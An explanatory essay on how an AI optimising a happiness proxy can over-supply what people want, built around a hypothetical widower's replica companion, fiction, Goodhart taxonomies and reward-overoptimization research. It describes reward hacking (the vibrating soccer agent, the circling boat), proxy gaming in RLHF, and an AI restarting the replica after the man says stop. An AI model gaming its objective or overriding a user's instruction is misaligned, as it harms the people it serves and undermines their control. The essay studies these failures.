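# Whether an AI optimising for human happiness could harm people by over-supplying what they seem to want

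## What is the worry about an AI that aims at human happiness?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long discussed a failure in which a system built to make people happy leaves them worse off. No one can measure happiness directly, so designers have to give the system something they can measure, such as smiles, ratings, requests or time spent. A system that optimises hard for that measurement may raise it in ways that don't benefit people. One form of this failure is over-supply, in which the system gives a person so much of something they want that they would have been better off with less. A science-fiction magazine printed a version of the idea in 1947, before such systems existed, and programmers and philosophers have argued about it since the early 2000s.

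Suppose a widower lives alone, and his grown children install an AI system in his house with one instruction, to make him happy. It can play music, suggest a walk, call his daughter, or talk to him in his late wife's voice, using a replica built from her letters and recordings. The system computes how calm he is from his pulse and the strain in his voice, using a wristband and a microphone. Music helps a little and walks help on some days, but he is by far the calmest when he talks to the replica, so the system starts it whenever he is alone. One evening he tells the system to stop. His pulse rises, and within an hour the system starts the replica again.

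Nothing has malfunctioned. On the chart his children look at, he is doing better than at any time since the funeral.

### Objectives, proxies and optimisation

An objective is the quantity that designers set or train an AI system to increase. The children wanted to improve their father's welfare, meaning how well his life goes for him, but the software's objective is to raise a calmness score. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for his welfare. Optimisation is the search for actions that raise the score. The software tries something, checks the score, and does more of whatever raised it, but nobody checks during this search whether a higher score serves his welfare.

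Much of modern AI does this searching through reinforcement learning, which *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) compares to a video game in which the program tries to score points. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each combination of situation and action. The program usually begins by acting at random, then settles by trial and error on a way of choosing actions that maximises its expected total future reward.

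Designers regularly get the rule wrong. Christian describes two graduate students in the 1990s, David Andre and Astro Teller, who built a program to play simulated soccer and rewarded it with a fraction of a goal's value for taking possession of the ball. It learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, taking possession many times a second. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points went with good racing. The boat left the course and circled in a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing. Children also exploit badly chosen rewards. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and soon found her forcing water on him.

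The widower's replica is like the harbour full of bonus items, because it lets the AI score well without achieving the intended goal. But the problem is harder to notice in the widower's case, because he looks well to anyone watching, while the boat is visibly not racing.

Chatbots get their objective from people's judgements, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christian traces this method to a 2017 collaboration between the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could write a formula for a good backflip, but people can recognise one, so a person watched pairs of short clips and chose which came closer. A few hundred choices, made over about an hour, were enough. OpenAI then applied the method to language. Paid raters choose the better of two answers to a question, and developers use those choices to train a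 reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores well. According to Christian, most of the widely used chatbots of 2024 went through some version of this process, though a few developers used related methods. The chatbot's objective is thus a predicted rating, and the rating is only a stand-in for whether the answer did anybody good. Raters comparing two answers cannot find out how the person who asked was doing a month later.

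### The idea in fiction and theory

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town until a rival opens nearby with sleek "humanoids". They work under a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", and one tells Underhill that "we exist only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind." They are sincere, and they take over the driving because it is dangerous. They confiscate his wife's needles, then her novels, which deal with unhappy people, and finally her sweets. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as her new teachers. The inventor who designed the humanoids, hoping to end war, tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on his brain, which leaves him cheerful, full of admiration for them and unaware that he made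 them. Underhill is terrified and says that he is perfectly happy too and will not need surgery.

Readers of the magazine already knew kindly robots from Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics, stated in 1942, forbid a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, points out that Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robot from a different angle rather than returning to the older tale of the hostile machine. Williamson later traced the feeling of the story to his childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in his crib too long and he could not hate the people who were smothering him. The story only partly anticipates the widower's case, since the humanoids over-supply care but take away much of what people want. Underhill's last speech still shows the trouble with proxies, because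 a system that counts declarations of happiness would count his.

Half a century later, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a serious proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He rejected laws like Asimov's as hopelessly ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to have feelings instead of rules, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness would discourage it.

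Hibbard was less naive than later retellings suggest. In the column, he also proposes that the machine value health, wealth and predictions of future happiness. He warns against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. His model is a mother who puts her energy into whichever child needs it. Making machines want our company outright seemed risky to him, so he suggests rewarding them when we want to be with them, which would lead them to attract our company without forcing themselves on us. This suggestion is the part of the column closest to the widower's case, because if a machine is rewarded whenever a lonely man wants its company, training will favour whatever makes him want it more.

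Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, raised the objection. In an early version, from a mailing-list exchange in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he remarked that a drug producing euphoria would satisfy the proposed objective, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In a later book chapter, the mannequins became molecule-sized smiley faces tiling the galaxy. Hibbard (2006) answered indignantly that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognisers of human expression that are more accurate than any person and will not mistake a molecule for a smile. Another rejoinder, *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one particular kind of neural network, and of caring more about dramatic effect than truth.

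Yudkowsky's fullest answer is the essay *Magical Categories* (2008), which quotes Hibbard's proposal and indignant reply, then retells an old and possibly untrue story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

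Apocryphal or not, the story illustrates that the same training examples can fit many different concepts. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures. Every way of sorting those pictures into "smile" and "not a smile" is a possible concept, so the number of concepts is 2 to the power of the number of pictures. Any set of training photographs people could collect is compatible with an enormous share of these concepts. The concept the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and the photographs don't determine how it should treat a kind of object that none of them shows. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley does not count as a smile. Yudkowsky replies that it seems obvious because Hibbard knows what the machine is for, and that the data never contained that knowledge.

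The essay then argues that even a perfect recogniser would not fix Hibbard's proposal. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix a human face in a permanent smile and make copies of it.

Hibbard was right that a capable machine can tell a smiling molecule from a human smile, but that doesn't settle which one earns the reward. The argument about permanent smiles doesn't depend on the machine confusing the two, and it has held up better than the imagery. A reader commenting under the essay called the smiley-face galaxy one of the stupidest examples Yudkowsky could have picked, and proposed instead a drug in the water supply that leaves everyone profoundly content. That example is better and more troubling, because the drugged citizens, like the widower, do feel content, whereas a galaxy of smiling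 molecules contains nobody who is happy and so is obviously a failure.

Yudkowsky's 2009 short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" dramatises this worry. Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes in a stone cell beside the most beautiful woman he has ever met, who came into existence five minutes earlier. A withered figure tells him that someone raised an AI on tales of what makes people happy, gave it the single wish that people should be happy, and added 107 precautions, including that it must never want to tamper with human minds. The AI concluded that, with their minds left alone, men and women cannot make one another as happy as purpose-made partners could. It has therefore moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal companions for both. It has also made Stephen young again and given him a body that thrives on cake. It expects humanity to be considerably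 happier "starting around a week from now". It knows that Stephen objects and that people would have programmed it differently had they foreseen this, but nobody programmed it to care. One precaution does work. The AI ceases to exist once 90 per cent of humanity has asked for its death, but everything it has done stays in place.

As far as the story shows, Stephen's AI aims at happiness itself rather than a faulty proxy, and it predicts happiness well. But the wish leaves out the other things people care about, such as Stephen's promises to his wife and his say in the matter. This is an example of value specification failure, which is harm that arises because an objective leaves out or misstates part of what its designers care about. Stephen's AI also makes the opposite mistake from the system in the widower's house. It overrides what Stephen asks for because of a prediction, while the widower's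 system mostly gives him what he reaches for. A designer who tries to avoid one of these mistakes can easily make the other.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a broader pattern "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his examples, a machine told to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles into a grin. If its makers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make us happy instead, it implants electrodes in our pleasure centres. Each correction rules out one method but leaves the next easiest one available. Even a machine that fully understood what its makers meant would still have the goal they gave it.

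Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, retell the example with drugs that flood the brain with dopamine and with virtual worlds in which people believe they are living perfect lives while their bodies waste away. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a guide once people make it a target. They also describe a case that needs no superintelligence. The designers of a recommendation system want to help people find worthwhile material, but they tell it to maximise time spent, and it ends up promoting whatever keeps users scrolling. The widower's case is similar, because a doting relative with a tape recorder could have attempted everything his system does, though less persistently and with less information about his pulse.

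### A dead wife returned

Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) is the nearest precedent for putting a bereaved man at the centre of the story, which none of these works does. Kris Kelvin, a psychologist, arrives at a research station above a planet whose vast ocean appears to be alive. He wakes to find his wife Harey in the room, though she killed herself years ago after a quarrel with him. Horrified, he tricks her into a small rocket and fires her into space. Soon another Harey arrives, just as affectionate, with no memory of the one he sent away. She cannot bear to be apart from him, and when he shuts a door between them she tears through it. He stops trying to get rid of her and comes to love her. Meanwhile, she works out that she is not the woman he remembers. She tries to kill herself but recovers, then persuades Kelvin's colleagues to destroy her without telling him.

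Lem's *Solaris* never confirms why the ocean sends the visitors. It may be a clumsy benefactor that finds the person a man misses most and keeps sending her back, but the scientists can only guess, and the visitors could equally be an experiment, a punishment, or something with no purpose people would recognise. In *Revisiting Solaris*, Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode (2021) argue that Lem presents even the ocean's unknowability as beyond adequate human description in concepts. They note that no experiment on the ocean ever gives the same result twice. An essay on Culture.pl reads the book as a pessimistic study of a species that sees its own reflection everywhere, and quotes one of Kelvin's colleagues as saying, "We aren't looking for other worlds, we're looking for mirrors". Lem was furious with Andrei Tarkovsky's film for making the story too psychological.

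The idea that the ocean is trying to please is one interpretation, and rather the sort the novel warns against. The events still closely match the widower's evening, because in both he sends her away and she comes back. The difference is that somebody chose the calmness score in the widower's house and could look it up.

### Three separate disputes

One reason people may disagree about that house is doubt about the measure. The widower's slow pulse and steady voice might reflect how his life is going, or little more than whether the replica is talking. Evidence could help decide which.

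Someone else may accept the measure, agree that the man is calm and would say so himself, and still believe he has lost something, such as time with his daughter or the truth about who is speaking to him. A better wristband cannot settle that disagreement. The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" may be entirely right about how happy Stephen Grass will be, but whether it has harmed him remains open, because that depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it.

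An AI can cause this kind of harm without intending to. Williamson's humanoids don't wish anyone ill. Stephen's AI tells him it is evil, but it says this to comfort him, in case he would like someone to blame. The widower's children meant well, and their system has a score and a method for raising it, but no aim of hurting him. Whether the harm was intended affects who should answer for it and what needs fixing, since correcting a badly chosen score is different from removing a wish to hurt.

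## When does raising a measure of happiness make people worse off?

The calmness score in the widower's house rises whenever the replica talks to him, and some of those conversations may do him good. Hypothetical numbers for his week can show at what point more conversations would start to harm him. They only illustrate how raising a measure can help at first and later do harm.

Suppose he has 20 free hours a week. He spends x of them with the replica and the other 20 − x on the rest of his life, such as his daughter, his friends and the garden. The software records only his comfort, M, while his welfare, W, depends on both parts of the week:

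M = 2√x

W = 2√x + 4√(20 − x)

The square roots mean that the first hour of anything does him more good than the tenth. The 4 means that the rest of his life does him twice as much good as the replica when he gives them equal time. The comfort is real and counts in full towards his welfare, and the wristband works perfectly, so neither false comfort nor a faulty wristband can explain what goes wrong.

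| Hours with the replica (x) | Comfort (M) | Welfare (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 19.5 |
| 12.8 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Another hour with the replica adds about 1/√x to his comfort and takes about 2/√(20 − x) from the rest of his life. At one hour a week, the gain is 1.0 and the loss is less than 0.5. At four hours, both are 0.5 and his welfare reaches its maximum of 20. Any time beyond that is over-supply, because he would be better off with less. He remains better off than he was without the replica until 12.8 hours, when his welfare falls back to 17.9. Software that maximises M would not stop at either point, because M keeps rising up to 20 hours. By then his welfare is 8.9, half of what it was before the replica arrived. The last hour alone adds 0.2 to his comfort and lowers his welfare by 3.8.

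Now suppose his children run a trial first and can measure his welfare as well as his comfort. They give him zero, one, two, three and then four hours a week with the replica. Both measures rise at every step, with a correlation of 0.97. Most people would accept comfort as a stand-in for welfare on that evidence. The evidence is sound, but it covers only weeks with four hours or fewer, and the software will go to 20 hours.

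### Goodhart's law and its kinds

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. Later writers extended his remark to almost any measure that becomes unreliable. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could occur in the widower's house.

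Regressional failure comes from noise. If a score equals the true value plus a random error, picking the highest scores also tends to pick errors that raised the score. Suppose the software looks back over fifty evenings and selects the ten with the calmest readings. Some of those readings were calm because of what he was doing, and others because he had taken a cold remedy or the wristband had slipped. Whatever he did on those ten evenings will look more calming than it was. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this is unavoidable with an inexact measure. It is usually mild, though, because the option with the higher score is still more likely to be the better one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It treats this as the easiest kind of failure to correct,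 since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a measure so far that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The children's trial is an example, because comfort and welfare rise together up to four hours and move in opposite directions after that. Sometimes the model is too simple, like a straight line fitted to the first part of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A low pulse could mislead the software in the same way, since a resting pulse of 60 suggests a calm man but 35 suggests a sick one. *Embedded Agency* calls extremal failure harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the system's behaviour can change sharply with little warning. The widower's welfare declines more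 gently, from 20 at four hours to 19.5 at eight, so anyone who kept measuring it would have time to notice.

Causal failure happens when someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. Before the children installed the system, most of the widower's calm evenings followed a visit from his daughter, which calmed him and also did him good in other ways. The replica calms him without the visit. Secretly giving him a beta blocker would do the same. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even when people understand the original relationship perfectly. An engineer who knows exactly how windy a valley is may still get less power than expected after filling it with windmills, because the windmills slow the wind.

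Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. Suppose the company behind the replica charges by the hour and learns that household systems choose activities by pulse. It can tune the voice to slow the listener's pulse, regardless of the voice's other effects on him. The widower could also game the score. If his children telephone in alarm whenever the chart dips, he may learn to sit still and breathe slowly when he is miserable. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

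The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this classification, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that regressional failure doesn't resemble anything Goodhart was talking about. The second objection seems fair in the widower's case. A noisy wristband would make some of the software's choices a bit worse than they looked, but it would not by itself reduce his 20 hours of ordinary life to none.

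### What the objective leaves out

In the 20-hour model, M is one of the two terms that make up W, rather than a noisy reading of W, and the software measures it exactly. The harm comes from the other term, which the objective omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove general results about objectives of this kind. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about, where more of any one attribute is better if the others stay the same. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives a machine an objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one, and the machine then maximises that objective.

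Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute the objective includes. That would raise its score, so it could not yet have settled. In the widower's house, the software could still move any hour left for the garden to the replica.

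An omitted attribute at its floor may not matter much, so this theorem alone doesn't establish harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem proves that, for any level of welfare, however low, the machine will eventually push welfare to that level or below if two conditions hold. The first is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or leaves welfare below that level. (In mathematical terms, the set of possible states at least that good is compact.) The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. They show that diminishing returns, which are common in real life, are often enough to meet the first condition. Conversely, they prove that if the first condition fails, a machine can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit without keeping people below a certain level of welfare.

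The theorem's unlimited loss does not apply to the widower, because his hours away from the replica cannot fall below zero and so his welfare cannot fall below 8.9. If he also had a volunteer job that protected 7.2 of his hours from the software, the software would stop at 12.8 hours with the replica and leave him exactly as well off as he was at the start. A longer shift would leave him better off than at the start, even though the objective would be just as incomplete.

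Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The system does best with 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. It ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, welfare first rises, then flattens and falls. This happens whichever two attributes the designers pick.

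They also explain why an incomplete objective often looks good early on. If the objective covers the attributes that currently do people the most good for the resources they use, and the machine wastes nothing, then raising the objective raises welfare as long as the world stays close to where it started. Comfort is that attribute for the widower until he reaches four hours. The children's trial went well for this reason, so its success is very little evidence of what would happen at 20 hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that people should keep revising the objective as circumstances change.

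An objective that includes everything people value can still lead to a bad outcome if it gets the trade-offs wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's criticism that the omitted-attribute model covers too few kinds of proxy. An objective might respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. Cross and colleagues therefore study objectives that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They consider the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the range of possible states is bounded, each of these states, including the one people like least, has some objective of this kind that will drive the world to it.

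Every way of dividing the widower's 20 hours is a state of this kind. An objective could give two points for each hour with the replica and one point for each hour of anything else. This objective would include everything he cares about, but software maximising it would still give him all 20 hours with the replica.

Other mistakes about trade-offs are much less likely to do harm. Suppose the designers get the square roots right but misjudge the weights. The software then maximises p√x + q√(20 − x), where p is the weight on comfort and q the weight on everything else, and chooses x = 20p²/(p² + q²). The correct weights, 2 and 4, give four hours. Equal weights give ten hours and a welfare of 19.0, still better than having no replica. He would end up worse off than before only if the designers gave comfort more than 4/3 the weight of everything else, when the correct ratio is 1/2. The margin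 for error is this large because the objective includes diminishing returns.

Cross and colleagues also have starker results. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction and can leave them in four positions, one of which makes two trains crash. Its values match people's values for the other three positions, but it ranks the crash highest. It would pass a test that allowed one disagreement in four. They prove that when the possibilities vary continuously, however strict a test of this sort is, some catastrophic objective will pass it, because the disagreement can sit in a tiny region that the test almost never samples. They note that they have shown only that such objectives exist, and that the one they construct is not particularly natural. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as a guarantee, but it gives no estimate of how often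 training would go this wrong.

Designers can also go wrong by rewarding something useful as though it were valuable in itself. Calm is partly a means for the widower, because he is more likely to ring a friend once he has slept and settled down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple case in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward but then keeps the system in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the designers also give a twentieth of that reward for being in the state that leads to the goal, the best policy is to stay there for ever. The children's system is rewarded for his calm at every moment, and nothing in that reward favours letting him use the calm for anything else.

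### Rare but enormous errors

Noise in a measure is usually a mild problem, but it becomes a serious one if some of the errors are enormous. Statisticians say a distribution has a light tail if extreme values quickly become rare, and a heavy tail if they become rare slowly. Adult height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

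The highest-scoring option out of a million is either very good or has a very large error in its score. When errors have a light tail, very large ones are so rare that a top score probably reflects at least some real quality. When errors have a heavy tail and real quality does not, a very large error is the more likely explanation, and the top score is almost no evidence of quality.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how the effect of choosing higher scores depends on the distributions of the true values and the scores' errors, when the two are independent. If both follow a bell curve, choosing ever higher scores keeps improving the true value, although the score becomes a weaker guide among the top options. If the true value has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential curve, the true value rises and then levels off,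 so further selection neither helps nor harms. The paper calls this weak Goodhart. If the errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, the true value rises and then falls, until choosing the very best scores is no better than choosing at random. The paper calls this strong Goodhart.

There is a fall rather than a levelling off because of how the errors are distributed. Under one typical power law, errors above a given size average one and a half times that size, so the larger the error an option needs to reach a given score, the further it tends to overshoot that score. Poor options need larger errors than good ones to reach the same score, so they tend to overshoot by more and fill the very top of the ranking.

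El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If a score has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, selecting a group smaller than roughly the top half can backfire. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent. To select safely from the top 1 per cent, the correlation has to be about 0.99995. The correlation of 0.97 in the children's trial would have impressed most people, but it is far below that level.

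Whether real AI training has errors like these is partly an empirical question. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to score well with a reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the chatbot's original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, relaxing the penalty lets real quality rise without limit. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. A chatbot could behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores extremely high. Its average reward would then rise greatly with almost no change in its behaviour, and it would be no more useful than when it started.

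They then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models by scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 answers from a chatbot, and by searching for text with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result, and the search produced only small gains. This is evidence against the worst case, but it covers only two fairly small models and a search that could reach only a fraction of the possible text.

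Independence is the less plausible assumption. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it, and they show how this can spoil the good result even when errors have light tails and average out to zero. If the reward model makes errors only about mediocre answers, only those answers can score above their true value, and strict enough selection will return almost nothing else. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and find that the simple rule about tails can even reverse. In one of their cases, large errors go with low true values, and selecting for the score drives the true value to its minimum, faster when the errors have a lighter tail. But when the true value and the errors are both normally distributed and the true value varies more, the true value keeps rising even if the two are related.

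The widower's problem is extreme dependence. The gap between his comfort and his welfare is 4√(20 − x), and the software controls x. It closes the gap by using up the rest of his life, so at 20 hours M and W are both 8.9. A check of whether the score matched his welfare would therefore give a perfect result in the week when he was worst off.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose preference drifts towards whatever he has already consumed. Each item the system recommends is a number, and his natural preference is 0.2. They drew 100,000 candidate systems and scored them with a test that used his correct natural preference but badly underestimated the drift. The test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores. The best true score was 56,539, but the candidate with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling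 evidence about the real world. It does show how a test on people as they are now can fail to detect what a system will do to them.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion from these results. They argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will turn harmful, because that requires knowing how the errors behave, which in turn requires a mathematical description of what people really want, and nobody has one. They also argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim seems right, at least for anyone who looks only at the proxy. The second goes further than the evidence, since the theorems cover particular families of distributions and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

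### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiments on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost far too much, so they used a fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

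They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later declined while the proxy score was still improving. They fitted a curve to each, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and R is the change in the gold score:

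Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that improvement. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Both curves have the same general shape as the widower's welfare, rising more and more slowly to a peak and then falling until the gain is gone.

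The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score a proxy of a given size would produce. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance as those of smaller models. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

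These declines are puzzling if reward models have light-tailed errors, because light tails should prevent them when the errors are independent of an answer's true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent. A language model trained to get high scores may find features, such as empty padding, that the proxy wrongly rewards and the gold model penalises, so that the errors coincide with bad answers. The researchers also allow that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open-source ones.

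Newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether this removes the problem, using GPT-4 to judge the answers, and found that it does not. Quality again rose and then fell, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing for a chatbot to exploit, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

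In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons they used to train the proxies but found no explicit law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer can move a model from its starting point before the available comparisons stop supporting the change. Developers need to know this, but the paper still describes accurate scaling laws as a future goal.

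All these experiments use a program as the judge instead of measuring anyone's welfare, so they show a proxy diverging from another program's scores.

### When the measure stays useful

People often rely on imperfect measures without disaster. A doctor who lowers a patient's blood pressure is using a proxy for health, and patients usually benefit, in part because the doctor stops at a normal reading. The results on omitted attributes depend on a machine that raises the measure as far as it can, a resource shared by the measured and omitted attributes, and omitted attributes that can get much worse. If any of these conditions is missing, the harm may shrink or disappear.

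The shared resource is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the widower talks to the replica only between two and four in the morning, when he would otherwise lie awake. He gives up nothing else he values, so however much the software raises his comfort, his welfare rises too. The same would be true if the conversations cheered him up enough to see more of his daughter, although someone would have to check that he did.

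How much he loses also depends on how good the rest of his life is. Changing the 4 in his welfare formula to a 1 would describe a man with few friends, no family nearby and bad knees. His welfare is then only 4.5 with no replica, peaks at 10.0 with 16 hours of it, and falls to 8.9 at 20 hours. The software still gives him too many hours, but his welfare ends up only about a tenth below its peak and twice what it was without the replica. With these square roots, 20 hours with the replica is worse for him than none only if the rest of his life carries more weight in the formula than comfort does. The comfort score is the same for both men at every number of hours, so the software cannot distinguish between them.

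The model also lets the software decide how the widower spends his week. In practice he can refuse, and if he refused everything beyond four hours, the incomplete objective would not harm him. The danger is greater if he keeps asking for more.

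## Why do people keep wanting things that do not make them better off?

Suppose the widower no longer tells the system to stop. He asks for the replica himself, at first in the evenings and then most afternoons. His children are relieved. They throw away the wristband and change the software's objective to supplying whatever he asks for most, which seems more respectful than monitoring his pulse.

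Recommendation software works in much the same way. It infers what users want from what they click on, how long they watch and whether they come back, then offers more of the same. This assumes that people's choices show what they prefer, an idea economists call revealed preference. Anyone who hopes to benefit people with such software must also assume that people prefer what is good for them.

### Two selves and one record of behaviour

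Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps before he notices. The host wonders whether to refill it. A refill may delight the guest, or he may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying. The paper goes on to analyse an online platform that, like the host, is well-intentioned. It assumes the platform is designed only to improve its users' welfare, not to earn money from advertising, so whatever goes wrong comes from how the platform interprets their behaviour.

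One model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. The reflective self thinks ahead, but it chooses whether to continue only when the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The user's benefit is defined as what the reflective self gains.

Suppose the replica tells the widower ten-minute stories about his marriage. Let v be the value to him of a story he wants to hear, and W the value of ten minutes spent on something else. After each story there is a probability q that he still wants another. Once he has had enough, further stories are worth nothing to him and each one costs him W. But he may not get up straight away, because each story has a probability p of drawing him into the next before he has thought about it. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of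 the content. On average:

Stories per sitting = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit per sitting = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the stories he wants and the second covers the ones he drifts into. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, he wants five stories on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Stories per sitting | Benefit per sitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
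| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 if he starts | −4 if he starts |

Software that tries different ways of telling the stories and keeps those that produce longer sittings will move down this table. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises time spent gives the user zero benefit. Beyond that level, the reflective self sees that a visit isn't worthwhile and stays away, so use drops abruptly from its peak to zero. This would explain the familiar case of someone who uses an app more than anyone else and then deletes it. The widower has less protection, because the replica is in his house and the system can start it for him.

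Longer sittings can also be good for him. If the stories become more varied, so that q rises to 0.875 while p stays at zero, he wants eight of them and gains 8. If q stays at 0.8 and p rises to 0.75, he also hears eight, but gains only 2. The software's records show an average of eight stories in both cases.

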